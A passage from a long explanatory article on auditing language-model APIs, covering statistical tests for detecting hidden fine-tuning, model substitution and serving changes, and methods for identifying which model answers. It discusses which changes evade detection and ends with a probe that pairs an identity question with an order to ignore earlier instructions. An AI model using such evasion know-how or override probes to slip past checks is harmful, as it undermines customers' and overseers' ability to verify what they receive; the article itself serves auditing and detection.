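|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | about 3,000 |
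| 16 | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | about 1,400 |
| 256 | $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 250 |

Their argument for the gap starts from the matrix $A$ of changes that full fine-tuning would make to one layer. Any matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength $\sigma_i$ called a singular value, and the size of the matrix is the square root of the sum of the $\sigma_i^2$. A LoRA of rank $k$ has room for only $k$ patterns. At best it reproduces the $k$ strongest, which gives a change of size

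$$\|A_k\| = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}$$

This can't be larger than $\|A\|$, and it grows with the rank.

The argument predicts the right direction but can't account for a factor of 3,000. The LoRA in the benchmark had rank 8, and the model's layers are 896 numbers wide. The eight strongest of a change's 896 patterns must hold at least 8/896 of its sum of squares, so the best rank-8 copy is at most about 11 times smaller than the change itself. The settings probably explain much of the rest. The benchmark applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which hold a minority of the weights, and used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs a higher one. A LoRA also starts as an addition of zero, so its first steps barely move the model, which fits the ratio shrinking as training goes on.

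This result doesn't show that LoRA is a good way to hide fine-tuning, because a provider that wants a LoRA to change the model's behaviour will train it harder. At a hundred times this learning rate, the rank-based test detected LoRA fine-tuning within the first pass through the data.

### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, collecting over 1.7 million responses. Because they had no independent confirmation of when a model had changed, they set a high threshold for detecting changes. They compared each run of 24 responses with the previous 24 and counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

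For $S$ to reach 1.0, the probabilities of the listed tokens have to change by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The shift of 0.19 in the example above would fall short, as would a single training step of the kind the test could detect in the laboratory. If a provider moved to a new model gradually, $S$ could also stay below 1.0, because the comparison goes back only one day.

Even so, they found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven providers. The average rate was 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had nine on 14 endpoints and Chutes had 11 on 71. OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints, compared with about six expected at the average rate. Two of the 37 are probably the same event, since they appeared on the free and paid listings of one model.

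The researchers asked some of the providers about the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or denied any of the 37 changes.

Of the 37 changes, 34 were on open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues find this troubling, because customers might expect a model with published weights to stay the same. Hosts can evidently alter a service even when the model's weights are public. This doesn't show that open-weight models change more often than closed ones, since companies that mainly host open-weight models ran most of the endpoints in the study. Some of the changes may be trivial. In one case at Chutes, the text of the listed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider had adjusted the component that converts tokens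 into text.

The main obstacle to wider use is that many endpoints don't return log probabilities. When the researchers tried all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 710 responded and 164 of those (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also make each check more expensive, as OpenAI did during the study in September 2025, when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter.

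### Prompts chosen for their sensitivity

With text-only access, a prompt like "x" reveals little per request. An auditor can do better with prompts whose answers change at the slightest touch to the weights. The idea is older than today's chatbots. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, considered a customer who uploads an image classifier to a cloud company and wants to check that the company is running it unaltered. The customer still has the original, with weights $W$, and uses it to search for an image $x$ that maximises

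$$\left\| \frac{\partial f(W, x)}{\partial W} \right\|^2$$

"Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks" (He et al.) checks a classifier using images chosen so that small changes to its weights strongly affect its output. An intact classifier always gives the same label to the same image, so a different label proves tampering. With fewer than ten such images, and only the top label visible, the method detected more than 99.95% of the attacks tested and had no false alarms.

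Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) records the 50 most likely first tokens for each sensitive prompt. The test raises an alarm if the served model's first token is outside that set. With five prompts, it detected at least 99.2% of altered models in every combination of five base models and eight kinds of change, which included full fine-tuning, LoRA and quantization. Detection was much weaker with one prompt, and LoRA was again harder to detect. On Qwen2.5-7B, a single prompt caught full fine-tuning 97.8% of the time and LoRA 56.2% of the time.

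The method can raise a false alarm when the provider changes only its sampling settings. When Bai and colleagues let an unaltered model choose among its 100 most likely tokens instead of 50, a five-prompt test gave false alarms 2.8% of the time. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) adds a check for shifts that a new temperature alone could produce, and reports up to 98.8% accuracy in detecting a minimal LoRA fine-tune from five prompts.

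All of these methods check the served model using only text, but designing the prompts requires access to the weights. For a closed model, only the developer or someone the developer trusts can do that.

### Border inputs

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, presented at ICML, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead find sensitive prompts by trial and error. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), searches for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token.

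To see why ties are useful, take a model that chooses between two tokens. If the first token's score exceeds the second's by $g$, the softmax formula gives the first a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

With a tie, $g = 0$ and $p = 0.5$ at any temperature above zero. If fine-tuning raises $g$ to 0.01, $p$ becomes 0.5025 at $T = 1$, and an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of replies to notice the change. At $T = 0.01$, $p$ becomes 0.73. At $T = 0.001$, it becomes 0.99995, so a model that used to give each of two answers half the time now almost always gives the same one.

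Without a tie, lowering the temperature makes the change harder to detect. If the logit gap goes from 2 to 2.01, then at $T = 0.1$ the model samples the first token all but about two times in a billion, both before and after the change.

Chauvin and colleagues prove this in general. They define a signal-to-noise ratio that determines how well the best possible test can detect a small change in the weights. For two tokens it reduces to

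$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{T^2}\, p(1-p)$$

where $\delta$ is the rate at which the change in the weights moves the gap. When the tokens tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4 and the ratio grows without limit as $T$ falls to zero. When they don't, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-g/T}$, which outpaces the growth of $1/T^2$, and the ratio falls to zero. The only changes that escape at a tie are those with $\delta = 0$, which move both scores by the same amount, and almost no change does that exactly.

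Exact ties between real numbers should almost never happen. They occur in language models because computers round the scores, and because the scores vary slightly between identical requests, which makes near-ties behave like ties.

An auditor can find these prompts without expertise by sending many one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeping those that get more than one answer. Under simple assumptions, trying each prompt three times usually needs the fewest requests. If a fraction $f$ of prompts are two-way ties, finding one takes $4/f$ requests on average with two tries per prompt and $4/f - 2/3$ with three. Four tries are better only if more than three quarters of all prompts are ties.

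### Two tied tokens and three replies

Once the auditor has some border inputs, the basic test compares the set of all tokens the model gave in response to an input when the auditor built the reference with the set it gives now. If the two sets differ, the test raises an alarm.

Suppose $k$ tokens tie and each is equally likely. With $n_1$ reference replies and $n_2$ new ones, an unchanged model triggers a false alarm only if some token fails to show up in one of the samples, so

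$$\Pr(\text{false alarm}) \le k\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + k\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_2}$$

If the model has changed, so that $k_1$ tokens tied before, $k_2$ tie now and $m$ of them are the same, the test can miss the change only if every reply happens to be one of the shared tokens:

$$\Pr(\text{miss}) \le \left(\tfrac{m}{k_1}\right)^{n_1}\left(\tfrac{m}{k_2}\right)^{n_2}$$

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues used 50 reference replies and three new ones per prompt. Take a prompt on which two tokens tie, and a change that leaves the model always giving one of them. Then $k_1 = 2$, $k_2 = 1$ and $m = 1$, and the chance of a miss is at most $(1/2)^{50}$, which is practically zero. The false-alarm bound is

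$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{50} + 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{3} \approx 0.25$$

When a prompt has two equally likely answers, an unchanged model gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, so one such prompt can't reliably show that a model has changed.

The experiments used five prompts, and the result depends on how the auditor combines them. If a mismatch on any one prompt is enough, as in the basic algorithm, an unchanged model sets off the alarm 76% of the time. If all five must mismatch, the rate is $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%. Hourly checks would still produce eight or nine false alarms a year. The strict rule also misses more changes. If fine-tuning breaks only three of the five ties, the alarm goes off only if the other two prompts each give three identical answers by luck, which happens about 6% of the time.

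In practice, Chauvin and colleagues use a graded score instead of a strict yes or no. For each prompt, they compute the total variation distance between the old replies and the new ones, and average it over the five prompts. If the old replies were split evenly between two answers, three new replies that all give one of those answers produce a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split produces 1/6. An auditor can then choose a threshold for the average that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate.

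Real ties don't behave exactly like coin flips. If a prompt's answers split 90 to 10, three new replies will be identical 73% of the time even if the model hasn't changed. Replies computed in the same batch may also round the same way, which would make identical answers more common than the formula assumes. An auditor would be wise to measure the false-alarm rate on the endpoint itself, during a week when no model change is expected, before relying on these figures.

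### Border inputs on test models and live services

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of full fine-tuning was 0.87. The $2.20 pays for a complete check of 15 requests every hour, while the $0.14 for log probability tracking pays for one request an hour, so the real price difference is much smaller than it looks.

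Border inputs can be found on far more services than log probabilities can. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 inexpensive endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 73% of them after trying 1,000 prompts each. The share rose to 78% when they tried 2,000 prompts and counted reasoning models whose first written step is visible. The search fails when a provider hides the reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first token. A service that ignores the temperature setting, as some newer ones do, would also remove the method's main advantage.

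An auditor has to search for border inputs on each endpoint separately. A border input for one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model. Even when two providers served the same model, being a border input on one raised a prompt's odds of being one on the other by a factor of only 2.4. One search found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API but none on Amazon Bedrock after nearly 15,000 requests.

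The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a persistent change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. A change that only breaks an even tie gives a distance of exactly 0.5, so this rule probably favours larger changes, in which the model starts giving answers that were rare or absent before. Eight endpoints met the rule, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the log probability study, though the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds.

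One of the eight has a documented cause. Together AI's public changelog records that on January 29, 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. Another entry, from January 23, records a redirect from DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1. B3IT had flagged DeepSeek-V3-0324 at two other providers, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that those providers may have made a similar swap. Together disclosed its change in the changelog, but a customer's program that kept requesting the old model by name would have started getting replies from the new one.

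## Is the difference fine-tuning or something else?

Once a test shows that an API's replies differ from the reference, it is tempting to conclude that the provider fine-tuned the model. Written out in full, that argument has five steps:

1. The API's replies differ from the reference replies by more than chance allows.
2. The reference replies came from the promised weights, running under the same conditions as the API.
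3. So the API serves different weights.
4. Nothing except fine-tuning would have changed the weights.
5. So the provider fine-tuned the model.

Equality tests and change detection support only step 1. Steps 2 and 4 need separate evidence, and either can fail when nobody has fine-tuned the model.

### Same weights, different replies

Different hardware has a mild effect on test results. Zhu and colleagues ran identical models on two types of Nvidia chip, the A6000 and the A100. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, their rank test flagged the A100 copies 6% to 9% of the time, and the MMD test 8% to 14%. More sensitive methods are more prone to this problem. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that log probability tracking can't distinguish a change of infrastructure from a change of model, so the 37 unexplained changes they recorded may include both.

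A changed system prompt usually has a larger effect, and it can do as much harm as fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot, Grok, answered users of the social network X under an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An auditor who noticed the difference would have had good reason to raise the alarm, but would have been mistaken to attribute it to fine-tuning.

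Providers also adjust the model's token scores before sampling. A presence penalty, for example, subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared, to discourage repetition. At $T = 1$, a penalty of 1.5 divides such a token's odds by about 4.5. According to *API-TAIL*, the developer of one widely used open-weight model applies a penalty of about that size on its own endpoint. An auditor who compared that endpoint with the released weights, run without the penalty, could wrongly conclude that the developer was serving a different model.

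An auditor can sometimes test a suspected cause by experiment, as Zhu and colleagues did when they restored the missing leading space in Hugging Face's replies. If the auditor has a reference copy of the model, they can add the suspected system prompt or penalty to it and see whether the difference disappears. If it does, the auditor no longer needs fine-tuning to explain the result, although the provider could still have fine-tuned the model as well.

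Step 4 fails if the provider has quantized the model or swapped it for another one. The weights are different in both cases, and the customer may have good reason to complain, but the provider hasn't fine-tuned the model.

### Anthropic's serving bugs

Through August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the replies had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate bugs in the serving systems and denies that the company ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second, a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips, sometimes put Thai or Chinese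 characters into replies to English prompts. The third was in the compiler, the software that translates the model's code into instructions for those chips.

These bugs would have been confusing to test for because Claude ran on three kinds of hardware, and different bugs could affect the same request on different machines. The misrouting was also "sticky", so a customer whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Two auditors testing in the same hour could have reached opposite verdicts, and each would have been right about the replies they got. Anthropic could inspect its own servers, yet its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it announced the root causes only on September 12.

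Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from the spring of 2026, in which three changes outside the model-serving systems made its coding assistant seem less capable. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from long-idle sessions, and a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of replies lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline, and Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problem at first. Customers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

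Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for all of this. The replies that customers saw would also have been consistent with a covert downgrade.

### The composite null

Honest providers run the same model in many different ways, so comparing an API with a single reference copy sets the wrong standard. A fairer null hypothesis is that the provider serves the promised weights in *some* legitimate configuration. Let $C$ be the set of configurations that the auditor accepts as honest, and let $P_c$ be the distribution of replies under configuration $c$. If $Q$ is the API's distribution, the hypothesis is

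$$Q = P_c \quad \text{for some } c \in C$$

Statisticians call this a composite null because it covers many distributions. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate must now flag no more than 5% of audits under each configuration in $C$, including whichever one looks most suspicious.

Allowing for every honest configuration protects honest providers but makes fine-tuning harder to detect. Suppose a model answers "heads" with probability 0.60 on the auditor's machine, but honest settings elsewhere can produce any probability from 0.55 to 0.65. An auditor who considers only 0.60, and is looking for extra heads, would flag an API that gives more than 625 heads in 1,000 answers. If fine-tuning had raised the probability to 0.64, this rule would catch it 83% of the time. An auditor who allows for the whole honest range would need more than 675 heads to flag the API, and would catch the same fine-tune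 only 1% of the time. Collecting more answers lowers that chance further, because 0.64 is within the honest range. The auditor can detect fine-tuning only if it changes the replies in a way that no honest configuration does.

What belongs in $C$ depends partly on what the provider promised. A 4-bit version shouldn't count as legitimate if the contract specifies 16-bit weights, but perhaps it should if the contract doesn't specify precision.

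### How API-TAIL tests for odd replies

TokenRhythm Technologies designed API-TAIL, published in October 2026, around this kind of null hypothesis. It targets partial substitution, in which a provider answers only a share of requests with a cheaper model. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the replies together, while partial substitution adds a few that are individually strange. API-TAIL therefore tries to cancel the common shift and then counts the strange replies. It requires the claimed model's weights, but only one text reply per prompt from the API.

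The auditor's copy of the model first scores each reply. At position $t$, the copy gives the token that actually appears, $y_t$, some probability $q_{t,T}(y_t)$ at temperature $T$. The token's surprisal is $s_t(T) = -\ln q_{t,T}(y_t)$, which is large for improbable tokens. The copy's probabilities also determine the average surprisal to expect at that position, $H_t(T)$, and its variance, $\sigma_t^2(T)$. For a reply of $L$ tokens, the standardized score is

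$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L} \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Suppose a model writes an eight-token reply, choosing at each position among four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T = 1$, the rarest token has a probability of 0.019. If the reply contains that token twice and the likeliest token six times, $z$ is 1.37. With three rare tokens and five likely ones, $z$ is 3.03. But if the provider's temperature is 2, rare tokens are less surprising, and $z$ for the reply with three of them is only 1.20. The auditor therefore needs a suitable temperature before deciding which replies are odd.

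API-TAIL finds one by trying every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and choosing the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero:

$$\hat T = \arg\min_T \left|\sum_{r=1}^{N} z_r(T)\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of replies in the audit. The fitted temperature need not equal the provider's actual temperature, and it also reflects some of the shift that a penalty or a system prompt causes. A few replies from another model hardly affect it. In one set of long replies, replacing 10% with another model's replies moved the average fitted temperature only from 0.849 to 0.869.

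The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3:

$$K = \#\{r \le N : z_r(\hat T) > 3\}$$

To set the threshold, the auditor uses the local copy to simulate many honest audits under each of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The threshold is the largest 95th percentile of $K$ across these configurations. With 200 replies, it was between 5 and 8. A threshold of 1 would have been enough if the scores followed a perfect bell curve, so most of the allowance covers honest variation.

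### API-TAIL on 26 honest endpoints

TokenRhythm tested the method on 26 endpoints that it classed as plain and honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate on any endpoint was 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

To measure power, the researchers mixed real replies from other models into batches from the claimed model. Short replies had up to 30 tokens and fixed sampling settings, while long replies had up to 400 tokens and used each provider's defaults. The table shows the power to detect 10% substitution in 200 requests for five of the eight pairings.

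| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper sibling | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier release, from a third-party host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |

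Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test had no power against 10% substitution once TokenRhythm recalibrated them to accept the same honest configurations. Those comparisons used short replies, with two replies per prompt for Model Equality Testing. In a separate check on Qwen3.8-27B, TokenRhythm gave Model Equality Testing its usual ten replies per prompt, and it still missed 25% substitution, even when the substitute was a DeepSeek model. Both tests measure the overall difference between two sets of replies. Honest settings also make that difference large, so a threshold that accepts them also accepts a fair amount of substitution.

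The false-alarm rate of 6.9% depends on which endpoints count as plain. TokenRhythm analysed ten others separately because they served 4-bit weights, ignored the temperature setting or added their own system prompt. One Qwen endpoint that documents adding a system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Five of the six Gemma endpoints in this group failed more than 10% of audits with long replies. When the researchers removed penalties from the list of legitimate configurations used for calibration, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short replies. An auditor who overlooks an honest setting may therefore falsely accuse a provider that uses it.

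Serving bugs could also cause false alarms. Anthropic's TPU bug, which put Chinese characters in English replies, would have looked a lot like partial substitution because those characters would have had very high surprisal.

### Why an earlier release is so hard to detect

Of the substitutes that TokenRhythm tested, Qwen3.6-27B is the closest to a fine-tuned version of the claimed model. It is the same size and is the same developer's previous release. API-TAIL almost never detected it when it was served from its developer's platform with default settings and long replies. Power was at most 0.07, even with 25% of requests substituted and a budget of 400. The same model was fairly easy to detect when a third-party host served it. The substitute was the same in both cases, so the gap must come from how the two hosts ran it. A deployment setting that looks legitimate can apparently hide the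 effects of a full release's worth of training.

A provider that fine-tunes a model and uses it for every request may be an even harder case. The fine-tuning would shift the whole batch of replies rather than add a few odd ones, and fitting the temperature is meant to cancel shifts of that kind. The experiments include no fine-tuned copy of the claimed model and stop at 25% substitution, so the method's power in this case is unknown. Passing API-TAIL is good evidence that a provider isn't mixing in a clearly different model, but it shouldn't much reassure an auditor worried about fine-tuning.

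### Conversation history changes the fingerprint

The composite null covers settings that the provider chooses. A model's replies also depend on the conversation so far, but most tests take their reference replies from fresh conversations. Tian found in *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) that this mismatch can lead tests to mistake a substitute for the genuine model, or the reverse.

When one model continues a conversation that another model began, it picks up the earlier model's style. Tian measured this with a classifier trained to recognise 11 models from their text. After four turns written by the claimed model, the classifier's odds that the claimed model had also written the substitute's next reply rose by a factor of about 680 on average. At a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, the classifier's detection rate for Claude Haiku standing in for Claude Sonnet fell from 87% to 54% after such a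 handoff. The substitute was not copying sentences, and the effect was still present six turns later. When Tian rewrote the earlier turns in the style of a third model, the replies moved toward that model instead, which suggests that the effect comes from style.

A model's outputs can also drift during a long conversation even when the model itself hasn't changed. Gemma-3-27B answers 3 about 94% of the time when asked for a random digit in a fresh conversation, but answers 7 about 77% of the time after a long one. An auditor who set the threshold using fresh conversations would therefore flag an unmodified Gemma in every long session and an unmodified Claude Sonnet in 28% of them. Tian also used a version of Model Equality Testing to compare nine models' answers in their own long conversations with reference samples from fresh ones. The test detected a difference for every model in at least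 55% of repetitions, but rarely did so when both samples came from fresh conversations.

Step 2 of the five-step argument had failed. The weights and settings were right, but the reference replies came from a different conversation.

### The Lineup test

Tian's remedy is to give the reference the same history. At each turn under audit, the auditor sends the full conversation, including the replies the customer actually received, to the official model several times. A classifier then scores how much each reply resembles the claimed model. If $m$ is the number of official replies, $a$ the number that score lower than the audited reply, and $b$ the number that score the same, then

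$$u = \frac{a + V(b+1)}{m+1}$$

where $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. As in the rank-based uniformity test, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the customer has been getting the official model. This holds whatever the history and however good or bad the classifier is. A small $u$ means that the reply looks less like the claimed model than the claimed model's own replies do.

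With four official replies, the lowest possible rank still leaves $u$ anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so no single turn can catch more than 25% of substitutes at a 5% false-alarm rate. The test therefore combines several turns with a formula from the statistician Ronald Fisher:

$$F = -2\sum_{t=1}^{k} \ln u_t$$

With $k = 4$ turns, the test flags a session if $F$ exceeds 15.5. If a reply ranks last on all four turns and $V$ is 0.5 each time, every $u$ is 0.1 and $F$ is 18.4, so the test flags the session. If the reply instead ranks above two of the four official replies on one turn, that turn's $u$ rises to 0.5, $F$ drops to 15.2, and the session passes.

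Tian tried the test on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with three substitutes for each. After four audited turns, the test had flagged 81% of the 240 sessions that used a substitute and 5.6% of the 160 that did not. The 16 official replies cost about 45 cents for Sonnet and 12 cents for Sol. A variant that compares numerical representations of the replies, instead of ranking one score, detected every substituted session with a 5% false-alarm rate.

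The choice of score determines which differences the test detects. In experiments on open-weight models, the classifier score rarely led to rejection after a new temperature, an added system prompt or 8-bit weights, with rejection rates between 0% and 14%. When Tian instead scored replies by their probability under the claimed model, the test rejected every session with a changed temperature. The classifier is better for checking which model is answering, but the stricter score might suit someone whose contract specifies an exact configuration. The classifier probably wouldn't help detect fine-tuning. It was trained to tell 11 models apart, so it might still classify a lightly fine-tuned Sonnet as Sonnet, and Tian didn't test a fine-tuned model.

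Like other tests that use an official API as the reference, Lineup can check a reseller but not the developer. The official replies also have to be recent. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and three of 24 genuine Sonnet sessions failed the test.

### What the last layer can reveal

All these methods test whether something changed. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) showed that sufficiently detailed log probabilities can also narrow down what changed.

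Before choosing a token, a model condenses the text so far into a list of $d$ numbers, $h$. Its last layer, a matrix $W$, turns them into scores for all $v$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$\ell = W h$$

The vocabulary size $v$ is much larger than $d$. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, $v$ is about 100,000, and the researchers estimated that $d$ is about 4,096. The model's scores always lie in a $d$-dimensional space determined by $W$ alone, so they can't be any list of 100,000 numbers whatsoever.

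In a toy model with three tokens, $d = 1$ and last-layer weights $W = (3, -1, -2)$, the scores are always a multiple of $W$, such as $(6, -2, -4)$ when $h = 2$. If the same prompt now gives $(1.5, -0.5, -1)$, then $h$ has changed, but the scores are still a multiple of $W$, so $W$ could be unchanged. If it gives $(3, -2, -1)$, the last layer must be different, because no value of $h$ could produce those scores with the old $W$. A new temperature divides all the scores by the same number, so they remain a multiple of $W$.

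Finlayson and colleagues interpret the possible results as follows.

| Scores for the same prompts | Space they lie in | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No update |
| Changed | Unchanged | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| Changed | Changed in only a few directions | LoRA |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning |

One test of the principle used Pythia-70m, an open model whose developers published copies from many stages of training. An output from one stage fitted that stage's space but did not fit the space of any other stage, even the ones just before and after it.

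The table can't always distinguish fine-tuning from other changes. LoRA changes the space only if the provider applies it to the last layer, and a common choice is to apply it only to the attention layers, as the TinyChange benchmark did. Such a fine-tune belongs in the same row of the table as a new system prompt, so the method can't separate the two explanations an auditor is most likely to be considering. The researchers left detecting low-rank changes to future work. A completely changed space doesn't prove fine-tuning either, because the provider may have swapped the model or stored the last layer at lower precision.

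### How much of this APIs still allow

The method needs log probabilities for thousands of tokens at a time, far more than the 5 to 20 that an API usually lists. Twenty numbers are no use here, because a space of 4,096 dimensions can generally accommodate any 20 values. Finlayson and colleagues got around this with logit bias, a setting that lets customers add a number to the score of a chosen token. Adding a large number $\beta$ to a token pushes it onto the list, and the customer can then subtract the effect:

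$$\ln p_i = \ln p'_i - \beta - \ln p'_{\text{top}} + \ln p_{\text{top}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's true probability, $p'_i$ is the one the API returns with the bias, and "top" marks the most likely token without the bias. The customer recovers every probability by working through the vocabulary a few tokens at a time. The researchers estimated that mapping the whole space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512, or $2,724 if the API returned slightly different numbers for identical requests. They knew of no way to do it without logit bias.

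Few APIs still return enough log probabilities to map a model's output space. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) named OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still offered log probabilities, and then only for a few models and with workarounds. Chauvin and colleagues did get eight log probabilities per token from xAI that year, which is enough to track changes but far too few to map the space.

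The 2025 paper also describes a finer test for auditors who can get full outputs. Just before the last layer, nearly all models rescale $h$ to a standard length, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. The last layer stretches that sphere into an ellipse in $d$ dimensions, and every output lies on it. In the experiments, outputs from four open models were several orders of magnitude closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other model's. The test even separated the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

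Checking an output against the ellipse doesn't require the prompt or the rest of the weights, so a provider could give the ellipse to a trusted third party. Faking a matching output without the model's parameters would be very expensive. For gpt-3.5-turbo, collecting enough data would cost an estimated $150,000, before any computation. But the ellipse depends only on the final layers, so the outputs still match if the provider fine-tunes only the earlier ones.

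Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that the order of the tokens is enough to identify a model, even without their probabilities. After a single training step on Pythia-70m, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, none of the 100 full rankings they tested was possible for the updated model. Storing the weights at lower precision also changed the signature completely, so a mismatch wouldn't prove fine-tuning. The rankings also have to be long. In one test on the 8-billion-weight Olmo 3, the researchers needed the 2,481 most likely tokens, in order, to tell the original model from the version trained to follow instructions.

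## Which model is answering?

Identification means working out which model on a list of known ones is being served. The auditor collects replies from every candidate, trains a program called a classifier to tell them apart, and then runs it on replies from the API. The usual kind, a closed-set classifier, always names one of the candidates, even when the served model isn't among them. This is a serious limitation for detecting undisclosed fine-tuning, because a secretly fine-tuned model can't be on the auditor's list.

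The evidence can come from active probes, which are questions chosen because different models answer them differently, or from passive analysis of the writing style in ordinary replies. Passive analysis also works on replies a customer saved months ago. Most people ask the model what it is before trying either method.

### Asking the model its name

With no system prompt, most models name the right developer, but some misidentify themselves. In *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?*, the Polish programming blogger Świstak (2026) asked more than a dozen models to identify themselves. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered Gemini 3.7 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B answered Claude, and LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan, answered Gemini. A one-line system prompt made Claude Sonnet 5 identify itself as "Super-LLM", a product of Świstak's website.

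*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports the same kind of mistake and attributes it mainly to training on text written by other models, often OpenAI's. Of the models tested, only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version. The rest gave at most their family name, so their answers couldn't distinguish an 8-billion-parameter Llama from a 70-billion-parameter one.

Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models about their identity 500 times each, in both the original and the 8-bit versions. At best, the replies named the model's family and developer. When the researchers asked directly about size or precision, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. They also used a system prompt to tell the non-Llama models that they were Meta's Llama, and most replies agreed. A few didn't, including one that read "I am an AI model trained by Mistral AI, not Meta AI".

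### LLMmap and its eight probes

A wrong name is still a clue if a model gives it consistently. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gives its name as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly gives Phi, so the mistake helps distinguish the two. LLMmap, which Pasquini and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025, collects clues of this kind.

A good probe $q$ has two properties. Let $R_{v,s}(q)$ be the reply of model $v$ under settings $s$, which include the system prompt and the temperature, and let $d$ measure how different two replies are. The researchers want

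$$\text{between}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{v \neq v'}\left[d\big(R_{v,s}(q),\, R_{v',s}(q)\big)\right]$$

to be large, so that different models give different replies, and

$$\text{within}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[d\big(R_{v,s}(q),\, R_{v,s'}(q)\big)\right]$$

to be small, so that one model gives similar replies in any application. They began with about 50 questions and repeatedly added whichever one raised the classifier's accuracy most, until they had eight.

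| Type of probe | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Identity, after an order to ignore earlier instructions | Who created the model; which model it is |
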